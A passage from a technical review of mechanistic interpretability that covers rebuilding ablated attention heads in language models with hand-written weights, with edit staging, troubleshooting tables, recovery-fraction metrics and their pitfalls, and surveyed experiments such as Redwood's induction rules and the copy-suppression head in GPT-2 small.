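M here includes the factor √d_head. Tiwari and colleagues only weakened patterns the head already had, so the existing keys could always express the result. They may not be able to express a newly written M. In Llama 3 8B, each key matrix reads only 128 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, so on average about 3% of a random direction's squared length lies in the subspace it reads. Replacing one induction head with another should work better, since the old keys must already carry the previous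 token's identity. If the existing keys don't carry what the rule needs, the researcher has to rebuild the whole group of heads that share them or give the head its own key matrix, which changes the architecture.

In the same paper, the effect of an edit depended heavily on the layer. The edits were meant to stop models that describe images from mentioning objects that aren't in them. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing the three strongest QK directions from every head in the middle layers modestly reduced such mentions. The same edit in the early layers destroyed the captions, perhaps because a few directions account for much more of the QK product there. The method doesn't model rotary positions.

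### An order of edits that isolates faults

If a researcher replaces all four matrices at once and the loss stays high, almost anything could be wrong. It is easier to go in stages, beginning with one head and leaving its partners as trained:

1. Factor the original OV product and reinstall it, as a check on the code.
2. Keep the original queries and keys and install the new OV weights. The attention pattern can't change, because a head's output never feeds back into its own layer's input.
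3. Restore the original OV weights and install the new queries and keys.
4. Install all the new weights together.
5. Repeat the stages for the other head in the circuit, then install both.

The losses from stages 2 and 3 needn't add up to the loss from stage 4. When Shihab and colleagues deleted the strongest directions from nine layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the QK edit lowered the GSM8K score by 25.1 points, the OV edit lowered it by 14.7, and the two together lowered it by 29.6. The QK edit raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by only 0.10, so a researcher who checked only ordinary text would have missed most of the damage.

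| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reinstalling the old OV product changes the loss | Wrong block, transposed matrix or forgotten bias | Logits against the untouched model |
| The right position scores highest, but attention is spread out | s is too small, or the stream is unusually long at that position | Score gaps against the recorded ones |
| Matches work nearby and fail far away | Token identity sits in fast rotary pairs | Score as a function of offset |
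| Attention goes to similar words | Too few dimensions, or overlapping token directions | The non-matching tokens with the highest scores |
| Attention goes to words that often follow the current token | Contaminated c_t vectors | Scores on random-token text |
| Attention is right, but the correct logit doesn't rise | Wrong sign, small g, or a direction that later layers don't read | Direct effect on the logit, then the later head's scores |
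| Loss rises where nothing repeats | Missing default target | Attention to the first token when there is no match |
| Other heads in the same layer change their patterns | The edit altered a shared key matrix | Their patterns before and after |
| Each half works alone, but the pair fails | Small errors compound | Both attention patterns with all edits in place |

### When a fit stops being a hand edit

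Almost every step above uses data, so writing weights is not sharply distinct from training them. The important difference is what the researcher fits to. The vectors a_t and c_t come from labels that the specification supplies ("the current token is t"), not from the trained head's behaviour. The scales s and g are copied from the trained head, but they are only two numbers.

Least squares can go much further. If X holds the head's inputs at the attended positions, one per column, and Y holds the outputs the original head wrote after attending there, then

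W_OV = Y Xᵀ (X Xᵀ + λI)⁻¹

is the linear map that best reproduces the old head, whatever the old head was doing. In GPT-2 small, a head's four matrices contain 196,608 numbers. Fitting them all to its recorded behaviour produces a copy, and a good score for the copy says nothing about the specification.

A researcher can test whether the hand-written specification or the fitting caused the recovery by repeating the fit with a specification that should fail, such as one that pairs each token with a random other token. If the loss recovers about as well, the fitting caused it. The researcher should also decide in advance which numbers to fit to the data, and measure recovery on text that wasn't used to fit them.

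### Weights that do nothing

The procedure assumes that a researcher can read a head's function from its weights and write a new one without unwanted side effects. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, give reasons for caution about both assumptions. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and multiplied its matrices together to get the direct effect of every token, position and learned feature on every other. There are about 331 million of these effects, or "virtual weights", and they all pass through a residual stream of only 256 dimensions.

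Some of the largest virtual weights are useless. The token "IN" raises the logit of "utions" more than that of any other token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. The connection is a by-product of squeezing many others through the same narrow stream. To find such cases, the researchers estimated how far each virtual weight moves the model's output:

effectiveness = ½ · average of Var_p(a)

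Here a is the vector of the weight's contributions to all the logits, and the variance is taken under the model's output probabilities p. The "utions" weight scored about a thousand times lower than the most effective weights from "IN". Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

A large entry in a head's token-by-token table is therefore weak evidence that the head uses that connection, and a rebuild doesn't need to reproduce it. Examining one path at a time can also be misleading. For one feature that responds to line breaks, the largest positive weights came from positions in the text, but a second path through attention almost exactly cancelled them.

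Writing weights by hand is harder than these pruning results might suggest. The researchers could delete individual virtual weights only in the expanded model. No edit to the original parameters removes one virtual weight without changing others, so any matrix a researcher installs will have its own interference weights. The pruned model was also far from simple, since it still had tens of millions of helpful virtual weights.

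### Parts that decomposition finds

If single entries are the wrong unit for editing, it may be possible to learn better ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, Goodfire, 2026) splits the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into simple pieces, each the product of one direction it reads and one direction it writes. The training method aims for pieces that the model needs on few tokens and can do without, in any combination, on all others. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and the model needed 205 of them on an average token.

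The pieces turn the QK circuit into a sum of query-key pairs, much like M above. If a query piece reads direction v_c and writes u_c, and a key piece reads v_c′ and writes u_c′, then

W_QK(δ) = Σ v_c (u_cᵀ R_δ u_c′) v_c′ᵀ, over all pairs of pieces c and c′

One such pair looks like the previous-token mechanism described earlier. The model depends on its query piece on 96.7% of tokens and its key piece on 99.8%, and the two interact most strongly at short distances. But the pair spans several heads of the second layer. Removing its contribution destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had it, and those heads appeared to carry information from largely different parts of the stream. A researcher who rebuilt only the strongest previous-token head, which gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, would leave out much of the mechanism and might not restore all the information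 the trained heads carried.

Braun and colleagues also made one edit by hand. They chose an MLP piece that responds to the first character of an emoticon and replaced its write direction with the unembedding direction for "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. They also trained low-rank updates to the same matrix. An update trained on ten examples disturbed nearby tokens less than the hand edit did but disturbed the rest of the data more. An update trained on 947 examples disturbed both less. The researchers call the example cherry-picked, and the edit changed an output without rebuilding an algorithm, but it shows that rewriting a single direction by hand can produce roughly the intended result.

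The pieces are not yet a reliable account of the model's parts. An optimiser searched for the combination of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal would change the output most. Removing the combination it found changed the output by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320.

A later method is easier to apply to large models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tie each piece to a feature of the model's activations and train it to reproduce the output of its own matrix. They decomposed one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B. In Gemma-2-2B, a language model shown four texts that activate a piece and one that doesn't picked out the odd one 62% of the time. For pieces from Goodfire's method the figure was 20%, which is chance. Cao and colleagues score the connection between two pieces by

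interaction = average of (c₂ active × output of c₁) · (u_c₁ · v_c₂)

The second factor resembles a composition score because it measures whether one piece writes where another reads. The first measures whether both pieces are in use on the same text, which composition scores do not cover. In the circuit that completes sentences with a name, the method found the known duplicate-token and induction heads and their links to a later head. Such pieces could supply read and write directions for a hand-written head, though Cao and colleagues did not use them that way.

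### Models with few weights, and a warning about pruning

Another approach is to train a model whose weights are easy to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task with every other part fixed at its average. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with the same loss.

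One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, using 12 nodes and nine connections. One MLP neuron detects quotation marks, and another records whether the mark is single or double. An attention head uses the detector's output as its key and the type of mark as its value. This arrangement is close to the labelled blocks of the toy model, and a researcher could probably rewrite such a head number by number. In another circuit, a head counts open brackets by averaging over the text. The researchers correctly predicted from this that long lists would dilute the count and make the model close nested lists wrongly.

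These models take a great deal of compute to train for what they can do, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to reach frontier capabilities. To explain an existing model, they train a sparse model alongside it, with learned maps that translate between the two at every layer. Their results with this method are preliminary.

Turner and colleagues raise a serious objection to the pruning step, citing a replication which found that pruned circuits can be small and easy to interpret but still misrepresent the model. In one test, the replicator asked for a nonsense completion, "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% right, although the model had never learned any such rule. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten nodes. Gao and colleagues showed that removing a circuit's nodes from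 the full model severely harms performance on the task. This is evidence that the nodes matter, but they could still do something different in the full model than in the pruned one.

Braun and colleagues ran into the same problem. Their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Running only six of the model's pieces raised that to 0.895, but only because nothing was competing with them. When an optimiser chose which of the remaining pieces to switch back on, and how strongly, the probability fell below 0.0005, so the six pieces are not a complete explanation.

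In the replication's most relevant case for rebuilding, an attention head in the full model attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit had lost the head's queries and keys, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its only remaining value nodes respond to names. A specification copied from that circuit would include equal attention to every token. The error would show up at stage 3 of the edits above, when the new attention pattern has to work with the full set of trained value weights.

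## Scoring the repair

The recovery fraction is the share of the ablation's damage that the new weights undo. Researchers can compute it from loss, accuracy or any other score, and their choice can greatly change the result for the same head.

### Five scores for one prediction

In a simple example with four possible next tokens, A, B, C and D, B is the right one and D is the tempting wrong one. Without the head, the logits are 0.5 for A and 0 for the other three. The original head adds 2 to B's logit. Of three replacements to compare, one adds only 1 to B's logit, another subtracts 3 from D's and leaves B's unchanged, and the last adds 5 to B's.

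| | Original | Ablated | Adds 1 to B | Subtracts 3 from D | Adds 5 to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of B | 67% | 22% | 43% | 27% | 98% |
| Top prediction | B | A | B | A | B |
| Loss | 0.401 | 1.537 | 0.851 (60%) | 1.308 (20%) | 0.024 (133%) |
| Logit of B minus logit of D | 2 | 0 | 1 (50%) | 3 (150%) | 5 (250%) |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.474 | 0.119 (75%) | 0.517 (−9%) | 0.615 (−30%) |
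| Attention similarity | 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 1 |

The percentages in brackets are recovery fractions. KL divergence compares the new probabilities q with the original ones p, and the last row uses the similarity measure of Hayes and colleagues, which compares the new attention pattern Â with the trained one:

KL = Σ p ln(p / q), over all tokens

similarity = Σ min(A_ij, Â_ij) / Σ max(A_ij, Â_ij), over all pairs of positions

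In this example, the original head puts 0.9 of its attention on B's position and 0.1 on the first token. The weak replacement splits its attention 0.6 to 0.4. The second puts 0.9 on D's position, and the strong one copies the original pattern exactly.

Loss ranks the strongest head first, although that head has made the model much more confident than it was. The extra confidence looks like an improvement on a single prompt, but over many prompts it would raise the loss wherever the repeated pattern doesn't continue. Loss also doesn't distinguish a head that raises the right token from one that lowers the wrong ones, and it hardly changes once the right token has most of the probability.

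A rebuilt head with half the original strength still gets full accuracy. Heimersheim and Nanda add that when several components contribute, a pass-or-fail score can register only the one that happens to push the model over the threshold. They still consider accuracy reasonable for a final check, since getting the answer right is usually what matters.

The logit difference gives a score of 150% to a head that doesn't affect B, even though the model still predicts A. Damage can also raise the score, because if the ablated model strongly favours D, anything that flattens its predictions brings the two logits closer together. Heimersheim and Nanda still trust this score the most because contributions to it roughly add up, but they advise checking the two logits separately. Probabilities don't add up in this way, so the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point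 or by 40. When *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared the two scores on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the last token of the subject stood out by a factor of 4.33 with probability and only 1.22 with logit difference.

KL divergence is the only output score here that ranks the weak replacement first, which seems right if the aim is to restore the original model. But it penalises improvement as much as harm, and it includes changes unrelated to the task. It also rises only slightly when the rebuilt head shifts probability to a token that had almost no probability in the original model. Giving such a token 5% of the probability, taken proportionally from the rest, adds only about 0.05.

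Attention similarity doesn't measure what a head writes. The ablated model scores a perfect 1, because zeroing a head's output block leaves its attention pattern intact. The score also counts every position equally. If an induction head attends to the first token at 90 positions out of 100 and to a real match at the other 10, a head that always attends to the first token scores 90/110, or 0.82, without doing induction. Hayes and colleagues found that higher similarity went with a smaller rise in perplexity when they substituted patterns, but they suspect that many of the best-matched heads in TinyLlama mostly attend to the first token and contribute little.

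### When the scores agree

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several scores because agreement among them is better evidence than any single score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested how far such agreement can be trusted. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits without changing any weights. They ran each circuit with the signals from the rest of the model replaced, and checked which one better reproduced the intact model's answers on new prompts.

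On four tasks in pretrained language models, KL divergence gave the better score to the worse circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method used to find the circuits. KL, logit difference and probability difference all three gave the better score to the worse circuit in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, or 8.5%. Only 144 of these mistakes involved a difference of five percentage points or more. The behavioural test also ran each circuit with replaced signals, so it isn't a neutral measure of which circuit is right.

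Geng and colleagues blame the replaced signals, which give the circuit inputs unlike those it normally receives. They selected 100 persistent mistakes and restored some of the original signals. The score then ranked the better circuit higher in 96 cases. Restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough in 60 cases. This problem should affect a weight rebuild less because the rest of the model keeps running as trained. The problem returns if the researcher also removes backup heads to get a clean measurement.

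### Why the recovery fraction is not really a fraction

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses a similar percentage in *Causal scrubbing*, its method for testing an explanation by swapping activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. Its "loss recovered" is

(randomised loss − scrubbed loss) / (randomised loss − original loss) × 100%

The scrubbed loss is the loss after the swaps. To get the randomised loss, the researcher shuffles the correct answers among the model's predictions, which makes a confident model do worse than an uncertain one. Suppose a model chooses between two equally common answers, always gives its choice a probability of 90%, and is right 90% of the time. Its loss is 0.325 and its randomised loss is 1.204. A model that always answers 50–50 has a loss of 0.693, so it "recovers" 58% without using the input. A score of 58% against this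 baseline therefore means something quite different from 58% against an ablation baseline.

Redwood's researchers note that the percentage can exceed 100% or be negative, and that it is not very meaningful as a fraction. They treat it as an aid for comparing losses. For a rebuilt head, a score above 100% can have several causes:

- The new head does the job more strongly than the old one, like the head that adds 5 to B.
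- The old head also did something that hurt on the test text, and the specification left it out. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same problem in circuits that omit heads which work against the right answer.
- The researcher fitted the output scale to the test task, while training had fitted the old head to all kinds of text.

A negative score means the repaired model does worse than the ablated one. In the toy circuit, a flawless induction head scored −39% when its partner head was missing.

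Scores below 0% or above 100% are common in circuit research. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a circuit for one type of ambiguous sentence had 348% of the full model's logit difference. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) reports values above 100% as overshoot, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, keeps negative values instead of setting them to zero. Setting them to zero would distort averages. Runs of −50% and 100% average 25%, but they average 50% if the researcher sets the first to zero. A score of 348% is not better than 100%, so it makes sense to rank repairs by their distance from 100%. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) describes a standard summary of this kind, the area between a circuit's faithfulness curve and the line at 100%.

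### Errors that cancel

A score of exactly 100% can also be wrong. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives an example with a known answer. A program should add up a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, but it adds 2 too many, so its average error is 2. A false explanation holds that the program ignores the last number. To test this, the experimenters swap the last number for one from another list:

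| Swap | Share of cases | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 becomes −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 becomes 1 | 25% | 4 |
| No change | 50% | 2 |

The average error is still 2. Random answers would give an average error of 6, so the false explanation recovers (6 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 100%. The mistake is visible in individual cases, because the error changed by 2 in half of them.

Many of a language model's errors could cancel out when averaged. If a rebuild lowers the loss by 0.5 on half of the tokens and raises it by 0.5 on the other half, the average doesn't change. The researcher should therefore also report the average absolute change per token and look at the worst cases.

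uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, did this for a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small that handles the name task. Over a million combinations of a prompt and a source of replacement activations, the KL divergence between circuit and model averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. Many of the worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, perhaps because heads outside the circuit respond to romantic contexts. Finding bad cases doesn't always take a large sample. The largest of 59 independent measurements exceeds the true 95th percentile with a probability of 95%.

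### The same circuit under different tests

The name circuit is also the best example of how much a score depends on experimental detail. Its discoverers reported that it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. They replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages at run time, then divided the remaining logit difference by the original one. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied the procedure:

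| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Cut individual connections outside the circuit instead of replacing whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at every position, ignoring the positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Calculate the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts that begin with the repeated name | Higher |
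| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

The last change is only in the arithmetic. Suppose the original logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's total by the original total gives 5/5, or 100%, while averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. When the model barely prefers one name over the other, the original difference is close to zero, so that prompt's percentage can be large enough to dominate the average. This probably explains why a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

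Some of these choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues argue, for example, that a circuit described as a set of connections should be tested by cutting connections. Other choices depend on what the researcher wants to explain. In one model compiled with Tracr, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activations with those from another prompt preserves this information, so the connection seems unnecessary, but replacing them with zeros removes the information. Both results are correct, because only the zeros test whether the model needs information that is the same for every prompt.

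*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger effect of this sort in 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence, extracted from five Pythia models. Keeping all of each selected component's outgoing connections, rather than only the selected ones, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A weight rebuild can't avoid this more lenient test, because the new head writes to the residual stream, where every later component can read its output. A good score therefore doesn't confirm that the head works through the connections in the specification. To check that, the researcher has to cut those connections at run time and see whether the recovery disappears.

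### Necessary, readable, reversible, transferable

A good recovery score is also only one type of evidence about a head. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four claims that researchers often run together:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Necessity | Removing the head damages the task |
| Decodability | A simple classifier can read information about the task from the head's output |
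| Ablation reversal | Putting the head's own saved output back into the same prompt repairs the damage |
| Cross-prompt transfer | Putting its output into a different prompt makes the model carry out the first prompt's computation |

The study covered instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The prompts asked for arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, and calculations with dates or times. Quirke ran the full transfer test on roughly eight of the 15 combinations of three models and five task types. All the replacements were activations inserted at run time.

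As Qwen read a question about adding times, restoring the output of one first-layer head repaired 82% of the damage from removing that head. Quirke then moved the head's output from an addition question into a subtraction question, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. But output from another subtraction question raised it more, by 1.338, so the head was carrying something general about the prompt rather than the instruction to add.

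Quirke lists eight heads or groups of heads for which restoring their output at the prompt repaired at least 70% of the damage. All eight failed to transfer. The eight are selected examples, and two of them are groups that overlap with heads listed separately, so the result isn't a failure rate for attention heads in general.

The failures don't prove that there was nothing to transfer. The same general technique worked with a known task signal in Qwen, raising success from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt left the task open. The signal had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else, which is the harder situation in which the heads were tested. A head can also help perform a task without carrying the instruction that selects it.

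A rebuilt head has to compute its output for each prompt, so success on new prompts is stronger evidence than ablation reversal. Transferring the rebuilt head's output between prompts provides another test. For an induction head, inserting output from a prompt where B followed A into a prompt where D followed A should shift the prediction from D towards B, while inserting output from another prompt with answer D serves as a control and should not cause that shift.

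### A minimum report

A small set of comparisons can rule out most of these problems, though no single number can rule out all of them. Each line below needs both the raw losses and the recovery fraction.

| What to report | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Results on held-out prompts, including new templates | The researcher fitted the weights to particular prompts |
| Several seeds, with the spread | A lucky sample or a lucky control |
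| Random weights of equal norm | Any output of that size would have helped |
| A wrong algorithm, built the same way | The fitting did the work, not the specification |
| The same head trained by gradient descent | A low score reflects the limits of a single head in that place |
| Loss and KL divergence on ordinary text | The head helps on the task by doing harm elsewhere |

Held-out prompts should differ in form as well as in the words that fill a template. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes a circuit for the name task derived from prompts with filler text. The circuit scored 0.18 on such prompts, 0.33 on plain ones and −0.18 on prompts with three people. All three scores are poor, so the example mainly shows that the sign can change with the template.

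Hand-written weights have no random initialization, so the seeds apply to the random controls, the trained head and the text used to get the token directions. Repeating the whole procedure on copies of the model trained with different seeds, if they exist, is a much stronger test.

For the random control, the researcher can keep the singular values of the new QK and OV products and randomise their singular vectors, which preserves the norm exactly. Random directions often pick up little of the residual stream, so the output may still be too small on real text, and its typical length needs matching too. This control doesn't necessarily score zero. In *Query Circuits* (2025), randomly constructed circuits scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on two multiple-choice tests.

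The repair is also worth comparing with the best of many random draws, as well as with their average. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applied this standard to ablation. Removing the 20 connections it had identified in GPT-2 left a faithfulness of 0.014, while removing the most damaging of 100 other sets of 20 left 0.758.

The wrong algorithm should differ only slightly from the correct one. For an induction head, a good choice is a head that attends to the earlier copy of the current token instead of the token after that copy. The researcher gives this head the same sharpness, default target and output scale as the correct one, and fits it to the same amount of data.

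The trained head gives an approximate ceiling for the rebuild, since training can stop short of the best weights. It should be the same size as the rebuilt head, with the rest of the model frozen in the same way. Suppose the loss is 3.00 originally, 3.10 after ablation, 3.04 with the hand-written head and 3.02 with the trained one. The hand-written head recovers 60% of the loss increase caused by ablation, which is 75% of what the trained head recovers. If the trained head had reached 3.00, the hand-written head's whole shortfall would more likely come from the specification or from how the researcher wrote it into weights.

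Splitting the loss on ordinary text by token is as useful for the repair as for the ablation, because a head that promotes every earlier token could do well on repeated sequences and still make the model worse at everything else. *Slaying the Hydra* makes a similar correction when scoring the removal of a circuit by subtracting the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the target task. For a rebuild, reporting the effects on the target task and on other tasks separately is probably better, because a single difference can hide a large gain on the target task and large damage to the others.

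## How much function replacements have restored so far

No published experiment appears to have ablated an attention-head circuit in a trained language model and then rebuilt it by editing weights by hand. The closest experiments each skip at least one step. Rivière and Trott edited the weights of Pythia heads to ablate them, but not to rebuild them. Language models have greatly improved a small Qwen model by editing its weights, but those edits, including the ones Kundu tested, changed MLPs or the output layer rather than attention heads.

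*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers copied the query and output weights of six attention heads from a base model into its fine-tuned version. These heads help a cue in the prompt sway the model's answer. Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, followed the cue on 80% of the test questions before the swap and on 81% to 82% after it, even when the researchers copied a whole attention layer. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the rate fell from 100% to between 95% and 99%. The heads therefore seem to do nearly the same job in both versions, but the swap doesn't show whether anyone understands that job well enough to write the weights by hand.

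### Curve detectors written from scratch

The best example of a function rebuilt in hand-written weights is still in vision. InceptionV1, an image classifier, has a family of ten neurons that respond to curves at different orientations. *Curve Circuits* explains how earlier layers build these neurons, and one researcher on the project then chose weights for a new network without looking at the original's. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but its design can be described briefly. Edge filters feed line detectors, which feed curve detectors. At each stage, the weights are positive where the smaller shapes lie along the larger one.

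The description can be this short because the circuit is symmetric. The ten neurons share one design at different rotations, and so do many of the neurons that feed them, so there is about 50 times less to understand. An induction head has a similar symmetry, because one matching rule covers every token in the vocabulary.

The researchers compared the two networks by measuring how strongly their neurons responded to synthetic curves. The hand-written neurons' responses approximated those of the trained neurons across a range of radii and orientations. But clean synthetic curves leave out much of what the trained neurons can handle. The trained neurons still respond to a curve when its colour or texture changes, while the hand-written neurons weren't robust to either change.

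This also compared two separate networks. It doesn't show how well InceptionV1 would classify images with the hand-written neurons in place of its own, so it gives no recovery fraction.

### Trained transformers rewritten as programs

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, came closest to replacing trained attention weights with simple, human-chosen ones. They trained small GPT-2-style models on artificial tasks, such as copying a string or sorting a list, and converted each model into a program in three steps:

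1. Translate the whole model into a variant of RASP. A first-layer head's QK product becomes four tables of attention scores, because both the query and the key can depend on a token or a position. If each layer normalisation acts like a fixed linear map, the program's output is exactly the model's.
2. Prune the program. An optimiser removes whatever has little effect on the output. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, this cut the program from 16,201,616 lines to three.
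3. Replace the remaining tables with matrices from a fixed library wherever the program still gives the model's answers.

The library includes the toy circuit's identity matrix I, which matches equal tokens, and its shifted identity matrix S, which matches each position with the one before it. In a model trained to copy strings without repeated tokens, library matrices could replace everything that was left after pruning, and the result was the textbook induction circuit.

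Huang and colleagues count a program as successful if it gives the same top prediction as the model at every scored position, on at least 90% of inputs. If the output had 50 tokens and errors were independent, the program would have to agree with the model on 99.8% of individual tokens to meet this threshold.

Success depended on whether the model could handle inputs longer than those in its training data. The researchers trained it on strings of up to about 50 tokens and tested it on strings of up to 150.

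| Tasks | Models that handled longer inputs | Of those, converted successfully | Models that didn't | Of those, converted successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as copying and sorting | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as balanced brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

These results are good evidence that small transformers can learn algorithms simple enough for a person to write down. But they don't amount to a weight rebuild, because the library matrices run inside a program and are not written back into W_Q and W_K. The library matrices can have one row for every token or position, so the rank limit of a real head doesn't apply to them.

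Agreement with the model is also a weak test of the mechanism when the model is nearly always right. Any program that copies strings correctly will agree with a model that does the same, even if the program uses the alternative induction circuit that copies positions. The better evidence is that each library matrix replaced a particular table extracted from the trained weights.

No one wrote the specification in advance either, since the method searched for a program that would pass. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, but they suggest that parts of a model might, with induction heads as the leading candidate.

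### Exact rules in place of attention patterns

In 2022, Redwood Research tested rules for both heads of the induction circuit in two-layer transformers without MLPs. For each head, the researchers compared the change in loss from pattern substitution with the change from ablating the head. Adam Scherlis described the results in a comment published with the paper that defined induction heads.

| Head | Where the rule makes it attend | Share of the loss gap recovered |
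|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Exactly one position back | 99% |
| Induction | The first token, and tokens that follow an exact earlier copy of the current token | About 65% |
| Induction | The same, with matches on the last two tokens included | About 75% |

If ablating each head had raised the loss by 0.100, the rules would have left increases of 0.001, 0.035 and 0.025.

The previous-token head was easy to replace because its rule depends only on position and always gives exactly one target. An induction head's target depends on the text, and a short rule doesn't specify what the head should do when there is no match or several, or how it should divide its attention between the candidates and the first token.

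The extra 10 points came from one of these cases. Suppose a text contains "A B C", later "D B E", and finally "A B". The simple rule looks only for earlier copies of B, so it sends about half of its matching attention to the wrong token, E. Redwood's induction heads also responded to longer matches, so they would favour C, which followed "A B".

Scherlis doesn't explain the remaining quarter. The trained head's OV circuit copies loosely, with some matching of tokens similar in meaning, but it was still in place, so its looseness can't explain the shortfall. Inexact matching in the QK circuit is a more likely cause. The later causal-scrubbing experiments also suggest that the textbook rule is too narrow.

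The 99% figure applies only to where the previous-token head attends. A hand-written version would also have to write the token's identity in directions that the induction head reads. Redwood compared each substitution with ablating that one head, so the figures don't show how well the two rules would work together.

### One head restricted to a stated rule

The Redwood models were tiny, but McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, tried to explain nearly everything that one head in GPT-2 small (layer 10, head 7, usually written 10.7) does on ordinary web text. They argue that it stops the model from repeating words too readily.

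Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers lean towards predicting "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

The head's weights fit this description well. McDougall and colleagues computed how attending to each token in the vocabulary would change every logit. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. They also built a query for each token from the model's output direction for that token, as if the model were about to predict it. For 95.72% of tokens, this query scored highest on the key made from the same token.

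These calculations use idealised inputs, so the researchers also tested the account on real text. They didn't write a new head. They discarded everything in the trained head's output that the account doesn't mention and measured how much of the head's effect survived. At each position, the procedure works as follows:

1. Split the head's output into the separate vectors it brings from each earlier position, scaled by its own attention weights.
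2. Apply the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model, a technique called the logit lens. This shows how strongly the model already predicts each token that appears in the text.
3. Keep the vectors from the 5% of earlier positions whose tokens have the highest predicted probabilities. Replace the others with their averages.
4. Reduce each remaining vector to its component along the output direction of the token it came from. Keep that component only if it lowers the token's logit.
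5. Measure how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones.

The score compares that movement with the movement from mean-ablating the head's direct effect on the logits:

effect explained = 1 − (average KL with the restricted head / average KL with the head mean-ablated)

The restricted head kept 76.9% of the effect. Step 3 alone, which tests where the head attends, kept 95.2%, and step 4 alone, which tests what it writes, kept 81.1%. The restricted head kept more of the effect, 88.1%, in the 1% of cases where ablation changed the predictions most.

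Part of the loss in step 4 probably comes from related words, because reducing the output to a single token's direction removes much of the head's effect on them. When the head attended to " prisons" in one text, the useful effect was to suppress " prison". In 42% of the cases the researchers examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but wasn't the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a closely related form, such as a plural or a capitalised version.

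Step 3 is easier to pass than its 95.2% suggests. In a text of 1,000 tokens, it keeps 50 positions, and the trained head still determines how attention is divided among them. McDougall and colleagues say they haven't explained precisely when or how strongly the head suppresses copying. They also applied the restrictions to the other heads in the last three layers, and many of those kept more than half their effect, although head 10.7 scored highest. The 76.9% is therefore less impressive than it would be if unrelated heads scored near zero.

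The restricted head recovered 82% of the effect when measured by average loss, but only 45% when measured by the average absolute change in loss per token. The scores differ because the head raises the loss on almost as many tokens as it lowers it, so many errors cancel in the average loss.

A stricter test of the attention rule recovered much less, 25%, with the OV side left unchanged. The researchers recalculated the head's score for each earlier token using only the part of the residual stream that points in that token's output direction. This part should be enough if the head simply attends to tokens the model is about to predict.

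They raised this to 61% by adding the directions of related words and fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. The scales and offsets total 100,514 fitted numbers, slightly more than the 98,304 in the head's query and key matrices. Many of the worst errors still occurred where the trained head attended most to a capitalised word. Query and key weights written from the one-sentence rule could therefore recover far less than 76.9%. However, a researcher could adapt new matrices to the narrower input, which the trained matrices never had to use alone.

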